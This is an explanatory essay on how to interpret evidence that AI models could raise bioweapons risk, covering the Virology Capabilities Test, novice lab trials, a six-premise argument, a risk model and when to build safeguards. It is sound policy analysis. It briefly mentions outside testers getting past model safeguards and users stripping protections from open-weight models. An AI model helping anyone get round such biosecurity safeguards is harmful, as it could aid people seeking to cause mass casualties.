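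In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because tests based on figures from published papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of real lab work. This is much the same as the complaint about the VCT's tidy questions. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes where its models still fall short. The benchmark tests how well agents interpret data, which is a large part of a scientist's job, but not whether they can handle samples.

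Some models have now come closer to that. In an earlier project, OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how a model proposes ideas for the wet lab, analyzes the results and tries again. *LabApprentice* (2026), a robotics study from November, gave its model more control. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments and ran them during the experiments, while people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results.

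With the right equipment and a team of researchers, a model can now direct some of the physical steps of lab work, so it is no longer accurate to write that AI can only give advice about it. This differs from what the 2025 headlines announced, and it doesn't bear directly on novices, who are unlikely to own the robot. The phrase "answers, not lab work" describes the VCT and most of the evidence so far, but writers should check whether it fits each new study.

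Chatbots' advice has improved, and software has taken over a few laboratory tasks. No one yet knows whether a beginner with a current chatbot would get further than Active Site's volunteers did.

### What a reporter could have written

In April 2025, a reporter could have written: "An AI model answered written questions about problems in virology experiments better than 94 percent of the specialists it was compared with, each answering questions in their own field. The study did not test whether the model's advice helps people do the experiments." In a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the Active Site trial put the first point more briefly, writing that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts "on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties". The researcher added that it remained unclear how much this would help a novice in the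 lab.

By March 2026, reporters had some data on whether chatbots help novices. People with little training in biology scored higher than the average virologist on a troubleshooting test when they could use chatbots. But in an eight-week laboratory trial, novices with chatbots completed the main set of tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet. Those with chatbots did somewhat better at growing cells, and the trial was too small to rule out a wider benefit. A reporter with room for only one of these studies should have picked the trial, because readers wanted to know what people can do.

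As of December 2026, the best AI models outscore every virologist who has taken the test, and they avoid some of the mistakes that misled novices in a 2025 laboratory trial. Researchers have also used a model to program and run laboratory robots, with people operating the bench. No published trial has yet shown whether today's chatbots make beginners better at laboratory work.

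## Arguments over inferring weapons risk from an expert comparison

News stories about the VCT often go straight from a model that outscored virologists to a terrorist with a virus. That step needs several more claims, which most of the coverage leaves unstated. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. A model gives better answers than experts to questions about laboratory problems.
2. An untrained person can get that advice out of the model.
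3. The advice makes the person more likely to succeed in the laboratory.
4. A lack of expertise is what has held attackers back.
5. Attackers can overcome the other obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection.
6. Safeguards do not stop the model from helping.

If all six premises are true, the model makes a biological attack more likely. The VCT provides direct evidence only about premise 1, and its written questions leave out the most hazardous material. Testing the other five requires different kinds of evidence.

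| Premise | What would test it | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better answers than experts | Benchmarks with an expert baseline | Strong for written questions |
| 2. Untrained users can get the advice | Studies of novices using models | Good results on prepared questions, mixed when novices wrote their own |
| 3. More success in the laboratory | Randomized trials in working laboratories | One large trial, with 2025 models and no clear effect |
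| 4. Lack of expertise held attackers back | Histories of failed and abandoned plots | A few cases, open to more than one explanation |
| 5. Attackers can overcome other obstacles | Tests of DNA suppliers' checks, police and intelligence records | Patchy and partly secret |
| 6. Safeguards do not stop the help | Attempts by outside testers to get past them | Varies by developer, and users can strip protections from open models |

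Evidence for one premise doesn't necessarily support the next. In describing its study of novices answering benchmark questions, Scale AI noted that people would still have to turn any knowledge into real-world action.

If the premises are independent, a reader who is certain of premise 1 and 80 percent confident in each of the other five should be only about 33 percent confident that all six are true. That calculation is a little unfair, because almost any argument looks weak when it is split into enough steps. The premises are also matters of degree. If a model's advice helps a few people slightly, the risk rises slightly, so most of the serious disagreement is about how much it rises.

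### The case for treating the result as a warning

Seth Donoughe of SecureBio made the historical argument to Chow. He said that people had tried to make bioweapons a fair number of times, and that one of the major reasons they failed was that they lacked the right expertise. He concluded that "it seems worthwhile to be cautious" about how these capabilities spread. The VCT can't confirm this argument for premise 4, because a test of chatbots contains no information about why past plots failed.

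Some of the history supports the argument that a lack of expertise is a barrier to bioterrorism. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), the GovAI report that Pannu cited to Congress, mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction but failed several times to make biological agents because it lacked the skill. The deadliest bioterrorist attack between 1970 and 2019 was the mailing of anthrax letters in 2001, which killed five people, and the FBI's suspect was an Army biodefense scientist.

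Two cases are not many, and the first may show only that attackers choose whichever weapon is easiest, since after its failures the cult made the nerve gas sarin instead. Expertise is also less rare than Donoughe's account might suggest. Righetti's central estimate is that about 89,000 people could already engineer a virus, so such attacks must be very rare in large part because few of those people want to carry one out. But Donoughe was talking about people who had tried, and his point holds up better if it is limited to people who want to cause harm. Expertise may be very scarce among them even if it is fairly common overall.

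In their AI Frontiers commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that risk multiplies as access widens. The increase depends heavily on how many people already have the skills. If chatbots gave those skills to 30,000 more people, the number of capable people would rise about a hundredfold from a baseline of 300 virologists. In their skeptical review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) mention estimates that 30,000 people have the skills and materials. From that baseline, the number would only double. From Righetti's figure of 89,000, it would rise by a third.

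The argument is therefore right about the direction even without an estimate of how many users gain the skills, as long as some do and at least a few of them are dangerous. To support "orders of magnitude", Hendrycks and Hiscott would also need a small starting number and evidence that many users become capable, and the VCT provides neither.

They made a better point about company policy, which got less attention. They wrote that some developers set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist, who has the skills to cause serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". If society vets virologists before letting them handle dangerous pathogens, it seems odd to treat a model that outscores them as harmless because it falls below an even higher threshold. The comparison isn't exact, since a virologist also has practical training and a laboratory, but it is a good reason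 not to require superhuman scores before treating a model as a possible concern.

### Safeguards that take months to build

The precautionary argument needs less evidence than the other two. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, a developer has to decide which questions a model should refuse, train it to refuse them, build input and output filters, test these safeguards and install them across its products. This can take months. A company that waits for proof of danger before starting will leave the model unprotected during that time, while hundreds of millions of people use it.

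Hendrycks told Chow that companies without good safeguards in six months would be "reckless". He proposed that they keep the models available but give unfiltered versions only to people with a legitimate need, such as university biologists, and leave the filters on for new users.

Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report and helped run the Active Site trial, came to a similar view even after the trial's disappointing result. In the METR post about it, Righetti distinguished when to start developing safeguards from when they must work reliably, two decisions that people tend to treat as one. Developing safeguards early takes mainly money and engineers' time. Switching them on also hinders researchers, because filters sometimes block harmless scientific questions. It is reasonable to ask for weaker evidence for the first decision than for the second.

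How much evidence to require also depends on whether a company can change a model's safeguards after release. Righetti suggested running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks imply, and tightening the safeguards on models already in use if a trial finds a problem. Developers of open-weight models can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded, so they have more reason to be careful before release.

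Premise 6 is truer of some companies than others. Tom Inglesby complained to Chow that the most "virtuous" companies spend time and money on this work while others don't have to. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic showed that a developer can catch some worrying users, but it couldn't show how many it had missed. Gounder (2026), a physician, stressed in *Anthropic report* that no legal guardrails had required the company to act.

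Those users were scientists, so premise 2, which is about untrained people, doesn't apply to them. A trained person might follow a model's advice more easily than a novice and notice more of its mistakes. This argument could therefore hold even if the argument about novices fails completely.

### Objections, and the replies to them

Peppin and colleagues asked whether the evidence justified governments' attention to AI and biology. One of them, Sayash Kapoor, later signed the June 2026 letter on DNA screening. They reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack or find information for one. The earliest involved about a dozen students and did not compare chatbots with the internet. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 found no statistically significant benefit over the internet. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give full statistics.

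They concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concerns. They argued that access to information is usually an early step toward an attack, and that no study had examined how it affects the later steps. They wanted researchers to analyze the whole path from intention to harm and describe more precisely who might do what.

Their review predates the VCT by four months, and some of it is out of date. They quoted a US commission's view, from January 2024, that chatbots offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. The VCT makes that view hard to defend, because virologists who could search the web still did worse than the best models, and Zhang and colleagues later found a large advantage for novices on the same kind of question. A study of 45 people can also miss a real effect. But they were right to call for research on the later steps, and that point applies as much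 to the VCT as to the studies they criticized. The Active Site trial has since tested the step from advice to laboratory work.

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, written when the VCT results were already available, Ho and Berg examined what eight AI developers had published about biological risk. They found that the evaluations did not give strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to make bioweapons. Four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published no such evaluations. Some of the published evaluations were hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125 percent. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether the scale went that high.

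Although they criticized benchmarks in general, they called the VCT "substantially more informative" about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, the other two tests that developers used most. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that the test's designers had inserted into published lab instructions, but a real attacker could read the correct version. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz. The VCT asks about practical know-how relevant to working with viruses, and they thought that a model's beating experts on it lent "special credibility" to the worry about amateurs. They were still skeptical of inferring uplift from any test in this format.

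They also disputed the Claude 4 system card's statement that the VCT was saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. The top score at the time was o3's 43.8 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement. The expert baseline is a useful comparison, but it isn't the maximum score, and the risk of an attack doesn't suddenly change when a model crosses it.

Some people who doubt that chatbots add much risk object that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which written tests don't measure. Ho and Berg replied that virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Jia and colleagues went further, arguing that basic laboratory skills are easier to learn than critics suggest. They pointed to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States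 in 2022, and to the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms.

Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers, courses and colleagues. The figures also pose a problem for premise 4, because if hundreds of thousands of people have the basic skills, a lack of those skills can't be the main reason attacks are so rare. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' argument that nobody should count on inexperience for protection, but harder to reconcile with a headline claim that chatbots have removed the decisive obstacle.

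The other objection is that a chatbot's diagnosis of a failed experiment is no use to someone who has nowhere to do the experiment. Ho and Berg quoted virologists who say that suitable laboratories are "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". The reply is that many people already have access to a laboratory, and that some attacks might not need one.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) replied earlier to the same objection. It argues that automation, outsourced laboratory work and community labs may make equipment easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around the other obstacles. The first claim is a forecast. The second is plausible, but it concerns different knowledge from the troubleshooting that the VCT covers, so a high VCT score is weak evidence for it.

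The reply about existing access also changes the attacker from the untrained novice of premise 2 to someone who already works in a laboratory. Laboratory workers need less help than novices, though the help they do need may be closer to what the VCT measures. A writer can reasonably worry about either group, but shouldn't assume that attackers are both as numerous as novices and as well equipped as professionals.

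### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

Righetti tried to put a number on each step, which most coverage does not do. The report concludes that capability tests "cannot tell decision-makers" whether to act, or how seriously, without further assumptions. It then states those assumptions for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000.

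The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past practical obstacles, the share who would want to try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. If better tools raise the share who could make a virus tenfold and change nothing else, the risk also rises tenfold, but from a very low starting point if hardly anyone wants to try.

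Righetti rated the available evidence as strong for the number of people and the likely deaths, but weak for laboratory success, the wish to attack and the chance of an epidemic. VCT scores bear indirectly on laboratory success and not at all on the other two factors with weak evidence.

The threshold for concern had two parts, neither of which was a VCT score. A randomized trial would have to find that AI enabled an additional 10 percent of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimated that if models met both conditions and no new safeguards were added, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. That increase amounts to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

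| | Central estimate, chance per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the thresholds | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| After both thresholds | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |

The ranges overlap a great deal, and the low end of the second row equals the central estimate in the first. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put the increase at 0.1 to 0.6 percent, but they had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, and Righetti suggested treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these capabilities.

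In the model, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises about sevenfold. The risk rises less partly because Righetti assumed that the newcomers would be less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. The model also assumes that some people become more willing to attack when an attack looks easier. Neither assumption has much data behind it, but a critic who rejects them can change the numbers and recalculate the risk, which isn't possible with a general claim like "AI lowers the barrier to bioweapons".

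No published trial has come close to the laboratory threshold. In Active Site's trial, slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with models than without. A reporter who wrote that AI "could raise the risk of an epidemic sevenfold" would therefore need to add that the figure depends on a result nobody has yet observed. Righetti advised that such risks would call for "action, but not overreaction", and the report compares targeted safeguards to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

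### The opposite error

A model that can't do laboratory work could still pose a risk, although some people infer that it poses none. It may be able to advise a person who is doing the work, much as a mechanic on the telephone may be able to tell a driver which bolt is loose. Whether the advice helps depends on the person receiving it.

Active Site's trial has encouraged this mistake. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people argued that it confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge. But the trial could not rule out a modest benefit, and the models it used soon became outdated. Righetti noted in the METR post that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

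The conditions of the trial could have hidden some of the models' usefulness. Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying the tasks outside their four-hour sessions and from asking anyone else for help. A determined attacker would face neither restriction and could work for more than eight weeks. Other conditions had the opposite effect, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks. Ho and Berg had predicted both kinds of distortion, and nobody yet knows which is larger.

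The trial also provides very little evidence about people with experience. If experts can make better use of a model than novices, as Hong and colleagues suggested, a model could still help trained biologists despite the null result for beginners. Righetti wrote that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success on new research is harder to define.

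The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed seem to have avoided the error. After seeing the trial's results, they lowered their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory much more than their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. They evidently thought most of the risk came from elsewhere, such as accidents or people who already had the skills.

### Giving a reason for caution without claiming proof

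When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action". It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, though their review found no strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs. These two conclusions are consistent, because a company that can't rule out a serious danger has a reason to act even if it hasn't shown that the danger exists.

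The VCT supports the first kind of claim fairly well. As long as models did worse than experts on such tests, companies could use a low score to rule out much of the risk cheaply and quickly. Once models did better, companies had to look for reassurance in slower and more expensive studies. Righetti estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million, and that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

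Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in the same paragraph that researchers had "now demonstrated" that chatbots amplify biological risk and that safety work should not wait for proof. If safety work should not wait for proof, they didn't need to say the risk had been demonstrated, and leaving that claim out would have made the paper harder to attack.

A writer can keep the two apart in very little space:

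- For a news story: "An AI model outscored most virologists on written questions about failed experiments. The study did not show that this makes an attack more likely, but its authors want companies to add safeguards now, because building them takes months."
- For a policy brief: "Companies can no longer point to low scores on this test as a sign that their models are safe. Until laboratory studies provide better evidence, they should limit the most sensitive virology advice to users they have vetted."
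- For a report on the 2025 trial: "Chatbots did not clearly help beginners finish the main laboratory tasks. Too few people in either group finished to give a clear answer, and the models are now out of date, so the result is a reason to repeat the trial, not to remove safeguards."

Each version contains a recommendation but no claim that a chatbot has made anyone able to build a weapon. The sentence "AI can now help anyone make a bioweapon, so companies must act" leads to much the same recommendation but bases it on a claim about what people can do, which the VCT did not test. If a later trial finds no benefit for beginners, that claim will look foolish, and some readers will think the same of the safeguards.
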